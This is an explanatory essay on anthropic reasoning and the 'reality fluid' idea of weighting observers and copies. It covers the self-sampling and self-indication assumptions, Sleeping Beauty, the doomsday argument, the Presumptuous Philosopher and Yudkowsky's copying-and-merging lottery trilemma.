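# Reality fluid and anthropic reasoning: how to weight observers and copies when making decisions

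## What has to be weighted, and why a decision needs it

Anthropic reasoning is the study of what observers can conclude from the fact that they exist and find themselves where they do. An astronomer who notes that our universe permits life has to consider that nobody could have observed the opposite. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence reaches us only because someone was in a position to receive it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built an early general theory of such effects. His doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), lists applications in cosmology, evolutionary biology, the direction of time, games whose players forget their earlier moves, and traffic planning.

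The problem gets harder when several observers have exactly the same evidence and any of them could be "you". This could happen if the universe is large enough to contain duplicates of a person, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right and people branch all the time, or if someone's mind ran as a computer program and could be copied like a file. In each case, forming an expectation or making a choice requires settling how much each candidate counts, and there is no agreed rule for doing so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the deliberately silly term "magical reality fluid" for whatever makes some observers count for more than others.

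### The coin-and-copies case

Suppose a laboratory holds a recording of a person's mind, detailed enough to run as a program. No other version of this person is running anywhere. The laboratory tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the laboratory starts one copy from the recording. If it lands tails, it starts two, in separate rooms. All the rooms look alike, and there is no way to communicate between them. The person learned the plan before the recording was made, so every copy remembers it.

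A copy wakes up and sees two questions on a screen. How likely is it that the coin landed tails? Will you take a bet on tails at the odds shown?

The copy knows that the coin is fair, so heads and tails were equally likely before the toss. It is unclear whether waking up should change those odds. One reason to think it shouldn't is that the person was certain to wake in a room like this whether the coin landed heads or tails, and evidence that would have appeared either way doesn't favour either outcome.

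Now suppose the laboratory repeats the procedure a thousand times, and each copy writes down a guess. We could score the guesses per toss, so that each toss counts once, or per copy, so that tails tosses count more because more copies wake after tails. Both methods tally the same thousand tosses accurately. The copy in the room wants a probability that matches the right tally, but it can't work out which tally is right by learning more about the coin or the rooms.

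On tails, two identical copies look at identical screens, so they will presumably give the same answer, and a copy that accepts the bet in effect accepts it twice. Whether this counts as two stakes and two prizes depends on whether the copies share a bank account and whether either cares how the other does. Neither detail has been specified so far.

### Observers, copies and weights

An *observer* is anything that can be in a situation and form beliefs about it. Most writers also assume that an observer has experiences, which is more questionable than it looks, as discussed below. An *observer-moment* is a brief stretch of one observer's experience. The smaller unit is useful because a single observer can face the same evidence more than once. If the laboratory ran one copy on Monday, wiped its memory of the day and ran it again on Tuesday, there would be one observer but two observer-moments,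 which the copy could not tell apart.

A *copy* is an observer who starts out with the same memories and dispositions as another. Two copies of a program stay identical as long as they receive the same inputs. Once one sees a red wall and the other a green one, the only experiences they share are those from before.

A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Some credences are about what the world is like, such as a credence that the coin landed tails. A *self-locating credence* is about who, where or when one is, such as a credence in "I am in the left-hand room." Someone could have a complete map of the tails world, down to every atom, and still not know which of the two people on it she is. The coin-and-copies case mixes the two sorts, because a copy that learned it was started second would then know that the coin had landed tails.

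Finally, a *weight* is the number that a theory gives to an observer-moment, a copy or a quantum branch to say how much it counts. Many writers call it *measure*. The waking copy has three candidates for who it might be: the only copy on heads (H), the first copy on tails (T1) and the second copy on tails (T2). Given a weight w for each of them, its credence in tails is the share of the total weight that falls on the tails candidates:

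credence in tails = (w(T1) + w(T2)) / (w(H) + w(T1) + w(T2))

The formula works for any weights, and the dispute is about which ones to use. A theorist might assign a weight to each copy directly, or assign a weight to each outcome of the coin toss and then divide it among the copies who wake up in that outcome.

### Three jobs for one number

"How much it counts" is vague because it leaves out what the copy counts *for*. The phrase could mean at least three things, and much of the later argument comes from people switching between them.

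One kind of weight sets how strongly a person should expect to see something. Yudkowsky (2009) discusses this kind in *The Anthropic Trilemma*, where he imagines pausing a conscious program, copying it and starting both versions. If one future self will see red and the other green, it seems that the program should expect each colour with 50% probability. He also asks whether someone who runs redundantly on three processors gets three times as much weight as someone who runs on one. The copy in the room needs this kind of weight to answer the screen's first question.

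The second question, about the bet, is about action. Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose LessWrong posts started much of this discussion, describes the task in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A decision algorithm has access to its own source code S and to a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it has to choose an output string Y. In the coin example, the two copies on tails have the same S and the same X, so they both output the same Y. To choose well, the algorithm has to weigh how Y turns out on heads against how it turns out on tails, and the rate at which it trades one against the other is a weight. Dai's description doesn't require this weight to equal the credence.

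Moral importance also has to be weighted. Suppose every copy that wakes up has a painful hour in its room. Is tails twice as bad as heads? A technician who watches all the rooms on a monitor can ask this too, though she has no doubt about who or where she is, so the moral question would remain even if nobody were ever uncertain about their own location. Unlike a copy's credences over the three candidates, which must add up to 1, moral weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, so two copies in pain might be twice as much pain as one, without reducing the weight of anything else.

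The clause about experience in the definition of an observer matters because a program that feels nothing could still reason about which room it is in and place sensible bets. If a being must feel to matter morally, the program's copies have a moral weight of zero, but they still need weights for expectation and for action.

People confuse these partly because the arithmetic looks the same each time: multiply something by a weight and add up the results. Wei Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, points out that standard decision theory multiplies probabilities by utilities (a utility is a number for how good an outcome is). Only the product affects the choice. If an outcome's probability doubles and everything at stake in it halves, the agent will act just as before. So if a copy is eager to bet on tails, someone who sees only the bet can't tell whether the copy believes tails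 is likely, or thinks it no likelier than heads but counts the prize twice because two copies would collect it.

The LessWrong post *Probabilities Are Not the Right Concept* suggests that basically everything about probability can be put in terms of bets. A reader objects that winning hypothetical bets and measuring how likely something is seem to be two different concepts. The difference is harmless in most of life, because one person places one bet and collects one prize. That stops being true when people are copied, so anyone who wants to reduce credence to betting has to say whose winnings the bet is supposed to maximise.

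A reader who replied to *The Anthropic Trilemma* gave a nastier example. Suppose you are going to be tortured in an hour. Should you spend the hour making as many copies of yourself as you can, none of whom will be tortured, to lower your expectation of torture? If expectation follows the number of copies, this looks like a good plan. But someone still suffers the full torture. A person who uses a weight meant for expectation to measure how bad things are will conclude that copying reduces the suffering. The plan would do some moral good only if making copies somehow made the person being tortured less real, and it's hard to say what that could mean.

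### Where the name "reality fluid" comes from

The idea that reality might come in amounts is one of four readings of a weight that Wei Dai sets out in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*. He applies them to whole possible worlds, and he finds something wrong with each:

- Only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. But it seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and since most possible worlds are lifeless, we would have to be very lucky to be here.
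- All possible worlds are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one I am in. But before I have observed anything I have no reason to favour one world over another, and the weights can't all be equal. (Infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1.)
- Some worlds are more real than others, and a weight is a degree of realness. But what determines how much realness each world gets, and how could anyone know it in advance?
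- All possible worlds are real, and a weight is how much I care about each. This is arbitrary too, though Dai finds it easier to put up with here, because people may be entitled to arbitrary values.

Dai notes that the view on which worlds differ in realness is "also sometimes called" the "measure" or "reality fluid" view. This is the earliest traceable use of "reality fluid", though Dai's wording implies that the phrase was already in use. The post was online by 20 December 2009, when a comment elsewhere on LessWrong linked to it. *The Anthropic Trilemma*, online by 27 September of that year, uses "measure" and "weight of experience" but not "fluid". The puzzle is older than the name. A commenter on that post recalls a "copying related probability question" sent to the Extropians, a futurist mailing list, in September 1997, and says that Yudkowsky and Bostrom both joined the discussion.

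In *Mixed Reference*, Yudkowsky (2012) discusses the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum outcomes, and asks whether a basic law of physics could just assign each quantum world a "fundamental-degree-of-realness a.k.a. magical-reality-fluid". He then says that anthropic problems involve a similarly mysterious quantity, since making more copies of people "presumably" makes their experiences "more anticipate-able somehow". He does not explain what the fluid is or why expectations should follow it, and he takes the need for such a thing as a sign that the explanation is unfinished. The word "magical" marks this gap, so saying that one copy has more reality fluid than another restates the problem without explaining the difference.

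People still use the term "reality fluid" fairly loosely. Some mean whatever the wave equation of quantum mechanics describes, and others mean any objective weight, as opposed to a subjective one. The LessWrong post *What Does "Probability" Really Mean?* (2022) revisits Dai's question thirteen years later to see whether the forum has reached a consensus. It contrasts "objective reality-fluid" with a "measure of caring" that, in its author's impression, many people prefer.

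In 2013 a reader replying to Yudkowsky usefully distinguished the question of how to reason about one's own place in the world from the question of how reality fluid is distributed. People confuse the two because similar considerations bear on both and both are poorly understood.

The coin-and-copies case shows that these are separate questions. Suppose an oracle revealed how the fluid is distributed, for example that each copy gets a full unit, or that each toss gets one unit and the copies share it. To form a credence, the waking copy would still need the principle that it should expect to be a given candidate in proportion to that candidate's fluid. The oracle's answer doesn't supply that principle, which may sound obvious but is a claim about rational belief rather than about what exists. A copy might also have a good policy for answering the screen without any opinion on whether realness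 comes in degrees. The reader thought the question about reasoning was the better understood one because some decision theories pick a policy without first asking which copy one is, though this won't reassure people who reject those theories.

Yudkowsky's post had proposed a penalty on claims that one person can affect an astronomical number of others, and the reader wasn't sure what kind of penalty it was. It could be a rule of evidence, under which people are unlikely to find themselves in such a position. It could be a fact about reality fluid, if there is less of it in such positions. Or it could be a fact about values, if people care less about each individual when there are more of them, though the reader thought Yudkowsky obviously didn't hold that view. The three versions are mathematically equivalent, so one can't tell from the equation which one Yudkowsky meant.

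## Rules for weighting observers

The best-developed rules for weighting observers are about credence, such as how strongly the waking copy should believe that the coin landed tails. Bostrom named the two that dominate the debate. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly drawn from some suitable group of the observers who actually exist. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), you also treat your own existence as evidence that there are many observers like you.

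An example in Joe Carlsmith's *A Stranger Priority* (2022) shows why we can't skip both rules and simply leave a fair coin at 1/2. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in white rooms either way. On heads he gives one of them a red jacket and the other nine blue jackets. On tails all ten get red. You wake up and see that your jacket is red. Surely you have learned something about the coin, since a red jacket was certain on tails and had only one chance in ten on heads. But it was certain on both outcomes that *somebody* would wake up in a red jacket, so if that is all you have learned, you stay at 1/2. To infer anything about the coin from your own jacket, you need some way of counting people.

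### Two ways of counting

Carlsmith treats both rules as ways of updating a prior over possible worlds. Three numbers matter for each world O:

- pr(O) is your credence in O once you have taken account of the ordinary evidence, but before you ask who you are in it.
- n(O) is the number of observer-moments in O that have exactly your evidence.
- r(O) is the number of observer-moments in O that belong to your *reference class*, the group from which you reason as if you had been drawn.

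The rules are then:

SSA: credence in O is proportional to pr(O) × n(O) / r(O)

SIA: credence in O is proportional to pr(O) × n(O)

"Proportional" means that you calculate the figure for every world and scale the results to add up to 1. Under both rules, you then divide each world's credence equally among the candidates in it who have your evidence.

SSA and SIA agree in the jacket case. SSA uses the fraction of people who have red jackets, which is 1/10 on heads and 10/10 on tails. SIA uses the number of people who have red jackets, which is one on heads and ten on tails. The ratio is 1 to 10 either way, so both rules give heads a probability of 1/11.

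SSA and SIA give different probabilities in the coin-and-copies case. If the reference class is just the copies, the single copy on heads is 100% of the class, and the two copies on tails are also 100% of it, so SSA leaves tails at 1/2. Under SIA, tails is at 2/3 because it has two copies and heads has one. SIA gives H, T1 and T2 the same weight, while SSA gives H a weight of 1/2 and splits the other 1/2 between T1 and T2. A copy that follows SSA will match the tally that scores each toss once, and one that follows SIA will match the tally that scores each copy.

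SSA gives 1/2 here only because we left everyone else out of the reference class. If we include the technician at the monitor, the copies make up 1/2 of the class on heads and 2/3 on tails, and the credence in tails rises to 4/7. With a million bystanders in the class, the credence is very nearly 2/3.

SIA avoids this because its result doesn't depend on r(O). Bostrom treats SIA as a step added to SSA that multiplies each world's prior by r(O). SSA then multiplies by n(O)/r(O), so r(O) cancels. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Radford Neal, 2006) shows that the result is the same for any reference class that includes everyone who could have your evidence.

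### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers mostly debate a version of this structure that involves memory loss. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. On Monday evening they put her to sleep again and toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her once more on Tuesday. She knows the plan. When she wakes without knowing what day it is, how confident should she be in heads?

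Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails, and she can't tell the wakings apart, so her three candidates correspond to H, T1 and T2. David Lewis defended a credence of 1/2 in heads because Beauty knew all along that she would wake up, and so learns nothing when she does. Adam Elga defended 1/3. His argument starts on Monday afternoon, when the experimenters tell Beauty what day it is. The coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet, so her credence in heads should then be 1/2. But the day was certain to be Monday given heads and only 50% likely to be Monday given tails, so learning the day doubled her odds on heads. Those odds are now even, so they must have been 1 to 2 before, which is a credence of 1/3.

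Bostrom thinks the puzzle has no single answer as stated. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, he calculates what Beauty should believe under different reference classes. If the class contains only the moments when she has just woken and doesn't know the day, the probability of heads is 1/2. If it contains all of her observer-moments, and she exists only for the experiment, the probability is 2/5, because her evidence fits one of her three moments if the coin lands heads and two of her four if it lands tails. As he adds more outsiders to the class, the probability approaches 1/3. He thinks this can vindicate both camps. People who say 1/3 often appeal to a long series of experiments, and if such a series actually takes place, the other runs supply the outsiders.

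### Bostrom's Observation Equation

Bostrom's stronger version of SSA covers cases like Beauty's by sampling observer-moments instead of whole observers. In his example, a man with severe amnesia spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, so he should always be 2/3 confident that he is in Room 1. Observer-moments can be any length, provided they are all equally long. Bostrom suggests measuring their length by the amount of experience instead of clock time. A mind running on a faster computer would then have more observer-moments per second, so speed would add weight just as extra copies do.

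The general form of the rule is in *Observation Selection Theory*, another chapter of the book, where Bostrom names it the Observation Equation. His thesis had already given it in this form:

P_α(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P_α(w_σ) / |Ω_σ ∩ Ω(w_σ)|, summed over every σ in both Ω_h and Ω_e

- α is the observer-moment doing the reasoning, and P_α is its credence function.
- h is a hypothesis, such as "the coin landed tails", and e is α's evidence.
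- Ω_e is the set of all possible observer-moments, in any world, of whom e is true. Ω_h is the same for h.
- σ stands for each of the observer-moments in the sum, and w_σ is the world that σ lives in.
- P_α(w_σ) is the prior credence in that world.
- Ω_σ is σ's reference class, and Ω(w_σ) is the set of all observer-moments in σ's world. The vertical bars mean "the number of", so the expression under the line counts the members of σ's class that exist in σ's world.
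- γ is the same sum taken over the whole of Ω_e, which makes the credences add up to 1.

For the waking copy, H contributes 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/2, and T1 and T2 each contribute 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4. These add up to γ = 1, so the share for tails is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

Bostrom adds an optional factor, μ(σ), to the equation for anyone who thinks that some observer-moments count for more than others. He has in mind the weights that the many-worlds interpretation attaches to observers, but says the factor could equally favour clearer or more intense moments. Reality fluid could serve as this factor, but the equation doesn't show how to determine how much of it each observer-moment has.

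### Doomsday and the wounded deer

The main drawback of SSA is that it lets people draw conclusions about the future from almost no evidence. In Carlsmith's example, humanity will either go extinct after about 200 billion people have lived or flourish until 200 trillion have, and you start with a 10% credence in early extinction based on ordinary evidence about nuclear war, pandemics and so on. If your reference class is all humans, you are one person out of 200 billion if extinction is early and one out of 200 trillion if it is late, so under SSA your evidence favours early extinction by a thousand to one. The odds go from 1:9 to 1000:9, and your credence in early extinction rises from 10% to over 99%.

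This is the *doomsday argument*, which John Leslie developed and credits to Brandon Carter. Elga's Monday argument involves a small version of it. If Beauty starts at 1/2 and hears that it's Monday, she becomes 2/3 confident that there won't be a Tuesday waking. SIA blocks both arguments. There is one person with exactly your evidence whether the species ends early or late, so your credence in early extinction stays at 10%.

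In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom applies the same reasoning to Adam and Eve. They are the only people alive, and they know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent argues that Eve needn't worry about getting pregnant, because they would then be the first two of billions of people, which is extremely unlikely. With an ordinary prior of about 1/2, SSA puts the chance of pregnancy below one in a billion.

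Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve form a firm intention to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Ordinarily the chance of such a deer is, say, one in ten thousand. But if no deer comes, they will have a child, and Adam will turn out to have been one of the first two of billions of people. Under SSA, that possibility is less likely by a factor of about a billion. The odds that the deer will come are therefore roughly 100,000 to 1 in favour, so Adam needn't hunt.

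Bostrom argues that this is less absurd than it seems. Adam's intention is a sign that the deer will come, not a cause, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. An onlooker outside the reference class would still expect no deer. If Adam had tried the scheme, almost certainly no deer would have come, although it would have been reasonable for him to expect one. Even so, Bostrom finds the remaining implications repugnant enough to look for a more general theory.

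### Who belongs in the reference class?

His repair lets different observer-moments use different reference classes. His example involves people who discover the colour of their beards, but the reasoning also applies to our copies. Suppose that each copy spends an hour in ignorance and then learns whether it was started first or second. (On heads, the only copy counts as first.) If every observer-moment is in one class, a copy that learns it was first should raise its credence in heads to 2/3, the same shift as in the doomsday argument. Suppose instead that copies who know they were first form their own class. Such a copy is then the only member of its class whether the coin lands heads or tails, so its credence in heads stays at 1/2. A similar repair can avoid the conclusion about the deer in the Adam and Eve case.

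This looks inconsistent. During its hour of ignorance, the copy should have thought "if I was started first, then heads is 2/3 likely", but when it finds out that it was started first, it thinks heads is 1/2 likely. Bostrom replies in *Observation Selection Theory* that the copy has lost information as well as gained it. It used to know that "this is an observer-moment that doesn't know its number", and this is no longer true. The usual rule for updating is meant for adding facts to old evidence, so it doesn't straightforwardly apply here. Bostrom claims only that this makes the smaller class permissible, not that anyone must adopt it.

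The reference class can't include only people with exactly your evidence. Everyone in the class would then have a red jacket in both of Carlsmith's worlds, so you could learn nothing about the coin from seeing your jacket. Bostrom mainly worries that, with so narrow a class, cosmologists couldn't test theories on which the universe is so vast that someone somewhere makes every possible observation.

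So the right class is somewhere between "exactly like me" and "every observer there is", and the probabilities can depend heavily on where. Carlsmith imagines that God creates one human and nine chimpanzees on heads, and ten humans on tails. You find that you're human. The probability of heads is then 1/11 if chimpanzees are in your class and 1/2 if they aren't. Neal makes the same point against the doomsday argument. If great apes belong in the class when they are clever enough, the odds of our colonising the galaxy depend on research into whether apes can learn language. If archaeologists found that an extra 100 billion people had once lived in China, his version of the calculation would double those odds. And if we sample intellectual communities instead of people, the argument favours colonisation, because the past had many separate communities, and so would a future after the collapse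 of civilisation, but a galactic civilisation would probably keep in touch and count as one.

Bostrom suspects that even after further argument "there will remain a subjective factor in the choice of reference class." He compares it to the choice of a prior, where he also thinks reasonable people can differ within limits. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, he therefore counts anthropic reasoning as scientifically respectable to the extent that it works for any reference class a reasonable person might choose. The doomsday argument is weak by that test. The coin-and-copies case doesn't do well either, because the credence in tails rises from 1/2 to 2/3 as the class widens.

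Neal rejects the comparison with priors. A prior expresses beliefs about what the world is like, whereas deciding whether apes or our computer-enhanced descendants count as "us" expresses an ethical judgement, if it expresses anything. Such a judgement shouldn't affect anyone's beliefs about how many people will live in the future. This seems right as a criticism of the doomsday argument, but it is harder to apply to the jackets, where using the evidence seems to require some comparison with people who aren't exactly like you. SIA makes that comparison without a reference class, which is a large part of its appeal.

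### The Presumptuous Philosopher and the case for SIA

The best-known objection to SIA also comes from Bostrom. In his thought experiment, two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one implies that the universe contains a trillion observers and the other implies a trillion trillion. Physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, since the larger universe is already a trillion times more likely.

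In a more extreme version, the physicists run the experiment anyway and get evidence that favours the smaller universe by a thousand to one. The philosopher still gives odds of a billion to one on the larger. After another experiment, the evidence for the smaller universe reaches a million to one, and she mortgages her house to bet on the larger one at odds of a million to one. Many people think a rule with this result can't be right.

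Carlsmith agrees that it's a very bad result but defends SIA anyway. He also has some smaller objections to the story. If SIA is correct, the philosopher was almost certain to win those bets, so a story in which she keeps losing is like one in which someone bets that Bob won't win the lottery and loses twice in a row. Also, nobody should be completely sure of a theory of anthropics. Someone who gives SIA 90% credence and SSA 10% might end up with about 10% on the smaller universe, which is at least less extreme.

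His main argument is that SSA leads to conclusions that are just as presumptuous. Suppose Earth is at the centre of a finite sphere of space, two cosmological theories disagree about the sphere's size, and everyone away from the centre can tell that they are. The extra observers in the larger sphere don't have our evidence, so a philosopher who follows SIA ignores them and waits for the experiment. But they do enlarge the reference class if it is broad, so a philosopher who follows SSA with a broad class concludes that the sphere is small without doing the experiment.

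Carlsmith also thinks SSA's excesses are worse in kind than SIA's. If you are the only person in existence, and God is about to toss a fair coin to decide whether to create a million others, SSA makes you almost certain that he won't create them. If a boulder is rolling towards a puppy, and you resolve to press a button that creates a trillion people if the boulder doesn't swerve, then under SSA you should expect it to swerve, for the same reason that Adam expected his deer. SSA also makes your credences depend on whether somebody you know you aren't was killed or never existed. And it pushes you towards solipsism, because in a world with nobody else you are the whole reference class. Carlsmith concludes that until someone finds a better theory than either, we should consider accepting what SIA implies about the philosopher.

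There are good replies to this. It mostly counts against SSA with a broad reference class, which Bostrom had already given up. *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, by Bostrom and Ćirković, responds to the physicist Ken Olum, who had used SIA against the doomsday argument. It argues that his defence of SIA fails and that one can reject the doomsday argument without SIA. Carlsmith finds it ad hoc to pick a reference class because it avoids a bad conclusion. That's a fair complaint, but SIA has nothing its defenders could adjust to escape the Presumptuous Philosopher problem.

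It is also hard to say *why* SIA should be true. Carlsmith offers a story in which God reaches into a hat full of possible people, so that you are more likely to come out the more often he reaches in. As he admits, the story makes little sense if the hat contains infinitely many people. Another story is that you are a random sample of the people who might exist, weighted by how likely each of them is to exist. Apply this to the waking copy. At first H, T1 and T2 are each 50% likely to exist, so each gets 1/3. But tails is now 2/3 likely, which makes T1 and T2 twice as likely to exist as H. Reweighting takes heads down to 1/5, then to 1/9, and on towards zero. One can stipulate that the update happens only once, though Carlsmith can't see what in the story would justify this. His case shows that SIA gives better answers than broad-class SSA in finite examples, and leaves it unclear what the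 answers rest on. (In infinite worlds, he concedes, SIA may be the worse off of the two.)

### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal tries to get SIA's answers without assuming SIA. In his method, *full non-indexical conditioning*, you update on the fact that someone exists with exactly your memories, including the most trivial ones, but not on the fact that this person is you. Beauty's wakings will differ in small ways, such as which way a fly crawls on the wall. If any given waking has a tiny chance ε of matching her present experience in every detail, then the chance that such a waking occurs at all is ε on heads and almost exactly 2ε on tails. Heads therefore gets a probability of about 1/3, and the argument doesn't need a reference class or the assumption that Beauty's waking is a random draw.

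He supports the answer with a case that involves no drugs or copies. A sailor has a woman in each of two ports, and he flips a coin. On tails he will have a child with each woman. On heads he will have a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, and you don't know whether you have a half-sibling. On heads your mother had a 1/2 chance of having his child, and on tails she was certain to, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If you later find that your city comes first in the guidebook, the probability of heads rises to 1/2, just as Beauty's does when she hears it's Monday.

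A defender of 1/2 can reply that the sailor's child might never have existed, while Beauty was sure to wake up. Neal sees no important difference, since we can think of her wakings as "children" of the Beauty who fell asleep on Sunday. He also gives her a companion, a prince who wakes in the same room on both days however the coin lands. When the prince finds Beauty awake too, he should clearly put heads at 1/3, because on heads there was only a 1/2 chance of seeing her awake. Since they have the same information and can discuss it, it would be odd for her to accept 1/3 as right for him but still answer 1/2 herself. If they try to agree by putting all their wakings in one reference class, SSA gives them both 2/5, and that figure would change with the number of companions.

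Relying on those trivial differences causes a problem for Neal's method. In the coin-and-copies case, the copies and their rooms are identical. Someone is certain to have these memories whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the method leaves the probability of tails at 1/2. Now let each screen also show a random digit. The chance that at least one copy sees a 7 is 1/10 on heads and 19/100 on tails, so a copy that sees a 7 raises its probability of tails to about 0.655. Any other digit would raise it just as much. A copy that follows this method can therefore predict, before it looks, that the digit will make it more confident in tails, which makes it hard to believe that the digit is evidence about the coin.

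Carlsmith notes the same dependence on detail, and adds that the method gives the wrong answer in the jackets case if the people in the jackets are otherwise identical. It also can't favor either theory in a universe so large that someone has your exact memories whichever theory is true. Neal restricts the method to universes that may be very large but are unlikely to contain two observers with the same memories, and he warns against trusting thought experiments that go far beyond anything realistic. That may be sound advice about flies and princes, but it doesn't help with programs, which a laboratory can duplicate exactly.

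### Was anybody sampled?

Under SSA, you reason as if you had been picked at random, although no such selection took place. Bostrom says explicitly that he doesn't believe in any process that assigns souls to bodies. Carlsmith asks why credences that imitate such a process should be accurate if the process doesn't exist, and says that Bostrom offers no account. Neal suspects that people who accept SSA without SIA tacitly imagine that everyone has a unique "essence" besides their memories, and that this essence was bound to appear somewhere.

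One can go further and deny that "I" refers to a random sample of observers. When a woman alive today says "I", the word refers to her because she is the one speaking. She could never have been a Roman senator or a settler on a distant planet, so it isn't surprising that she is neither, and the doomsday argument lacks its starting premise.

This objection works well against reference classes that include people you know you aren't. It is weaker when a copy can't tell which of two rooms it is in. The copy needs some credence about its room, and 50% is reasonable because it has no grounds to favour either, whether or not anyone drew lots. The objection also doesn't settle the dispute about the coin, since a copy can agree that nobody sampled it and still wonder whether two copies on tails should count for more than one on heads.

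*Anthropics without Reference Classes*, an essay by Brian Tomasik on the website Reducing Suffering, makes a more radical suggestion. It proposes that you think of yourself as all your copies at once, so that there is no question of which copy you are, and use ordinary non-anthropic priors to decide between hypotheses about the world. On heads "you" are one running program and on tails "you" are two, but some version of you wakes up either way, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2. The jacket example seems to bring back the old problem, because someone wears a red jacket on both outcomes. But on tails ten people in red jackets would act on the same reasoning, so a choice that is good for each of them does ten times as much good. The number of observers, which SIA uses to set probabilities, would instead affect the stakes of the decision.

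## Copying and merging: the anthropic trilemma

SSA and SIA are rules for working out where you are now, but people also want to know what will happen to them next. A program that can split into copies can presumably merge again, so the number of copies can fall as well as rise. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky combines these two points to get what looks like a way to win the lottery by copying yourself.

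### A trick for winning the lottery

Suppose you are a conscious computer program. The trick has four steps:

1. You buy a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The draw depends on a quantum event, so if the many-worlds interpretation is right, your ticket wins in some branch.
2. Just before the draw, you suspend yourself.
3. If the ticket loses, the computer simply wakes you up.
4. If it wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of you and wakes them for ten seconds, long enough to see that they have won. It then suspends them, merges them into one program and starts that program.

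To merge two copies, the computer compares them bit by bit. If every bit matches, it writes a single program, and if any bit differs, it deletes everything. The merged program therefore depends equally on both originals, since a change to either would have prevented it from existing. This makes it harder to say that one copy survived and the computer threw the other away.

Now suppose that each copy has as much weight as you had before. (Yudkowsky assumes this because denying it causes trouble in universes large enough to contain every possible brain.) The weights are then:

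5 seconds after waking: winning has 1/1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000, and losing has about 1

15 seconds after waking: winning has 1/1,000,000,000 × 1, and losing has about 1

So at five seconds, your probability of being a winner should be 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. At fifteen seconds, it is back to one in a billion. Choosing SSA over SIA doesn't help, because the winners and losers all exist, in different branches, and SSA counts everyone who exists.

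There is another way to work out the figure for fifteen seconds. The *chain rule* of probability lets you calculate the chance of a later event from the chances of the earlier events that could lead to it:

P(win at 15) = P(win at 15 | win at 5) × P(win at 5) + P(win at 15 | lose at 5) × P(lose at 5)

Whether you have won or lost doesn't change between five seconds and fifteen, so the sum is 1 × 0.999 + 0 × 0.001 = 99.9%. If that is right, you can pay for ten seconds of computing and be almost certain to find yourself permanently rich. Nobody else would notice anything odd, because they would still see you lose in all but one in a billion branches.

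### Five ways out

Yudkowsky lists five responses, and each of them gives up something that seems obvious.

You could accept that the trick works, which keeps the chain rule and the assumption that copies add weight. But this gives people what Yudkowsky calls "anthropic psychic powers", because anyone could raise their chance of experiencing a branch by briefly running more copies there. It also means that weight can't depend only on what is running now. At fifteen seconds the winner is one program on one computer, just like a winner who never tried the trick, yet the winner's weight would have to be 1,000 times the loser's.

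When Yudkowsky put the problem to him, Bostrom answered that you should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. Weight then matches the number of copies at every moment, but this violates the chain rule of probability. You would be nearly sure of seeing a winning screen, sure that anyone who sees one will still be a winner ten seconds later, and nearly sure of being a loser by then. *Duplication versus probability*, a later LessWrong post, gives an example that makes this kind of shifting expectation look worse. A lever creates one copy of you immediately and a million more after five seconds. If you assign probabilities to being each of these people, you seem to have to change them when the million appear, although you haven't seen anything new.

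A third response is to deny that there is any fact about what *you* will experience next. In five seconds there will be an Eliezer Yudkowsky and a Britney Spears, and on this view it is meaningless to say that the present Yudkowsky will continue as one of them and not the other. The lottery question then has no answer, because there is no continuing person for it to be about. Selfishness would make no sense either, and a selfish person could jump off a cliff without worrying, since somebody else would hit the ground. Yudkowsky doesn't believe he could do that. He also thinks that denying continuity would leave him just as confused about what it means to exist or to have experiences.

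Quantum mechanics may offer another way out. If you split into a trillion quantum branches and later recombined them, which is possible in theory inside a quantum computer, the branches would divide your original weight. The weight of winning would never increase, so the trick would fail and the chain rule would hold. But Yudkowsky can't see how to get a similar rule for ordinary copying, where someone can add processors or move them from one mind to another.

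The remaining option is to deny that identical copies add any weight. A trillion winners looking at the same screen would then count as one winner, and the trick seems to fail at the first step. Yudkowsky lists five options but calls the problem a trilemma, partly because he doubts that this one changes anything.

### Forgetting instead of merging

Suppose the computer shows each of the trillion winners a different number. They now have different experiences, so they should count separately even for someone who thinks identical copies count once. Ten seconds later they all forget their numbers. They are identical again, so on that view they count as one. The weight of winning has gone up a trillionfold and come back down, as it did when the computer merged them.

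This version is harder to dismiss because forgetting is ordinary. Nobody thinks a person dies, or stops having experiences, when she forgets what she had for lunch.

The futurist Alexey Turchin takes the idea further in *Magic by forgetting*. Suppose you have a rare disease and enter a blank state of mind in which you forget that you have it. Many near-copies of you in parallel worlds enter the same state, and most of them are healthy. While your mind is blank, you can't be told apart from any of them, so you can use Bostrom's version of SSA for observer-moments and reason as if you were a random member of the group. Your next observer-moment will then probably be a healthy one. Turchin admits that there can't be observable evidence that this works. He also warns that, by the same logic, the things you love could vanish as soon as you stop looking at them.

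A reader replied to Turchin that he should draw a finite set of worlds and do the arithmetic. Suppose one person in a thousand is ill, and all thousand forget who it is. When they check, one of them is still ill. If we say that the sick person has "moved" into a healthy life, then a healthy person has moved into the sick one. Nobody feels relief either, since that would require remembering the disease.

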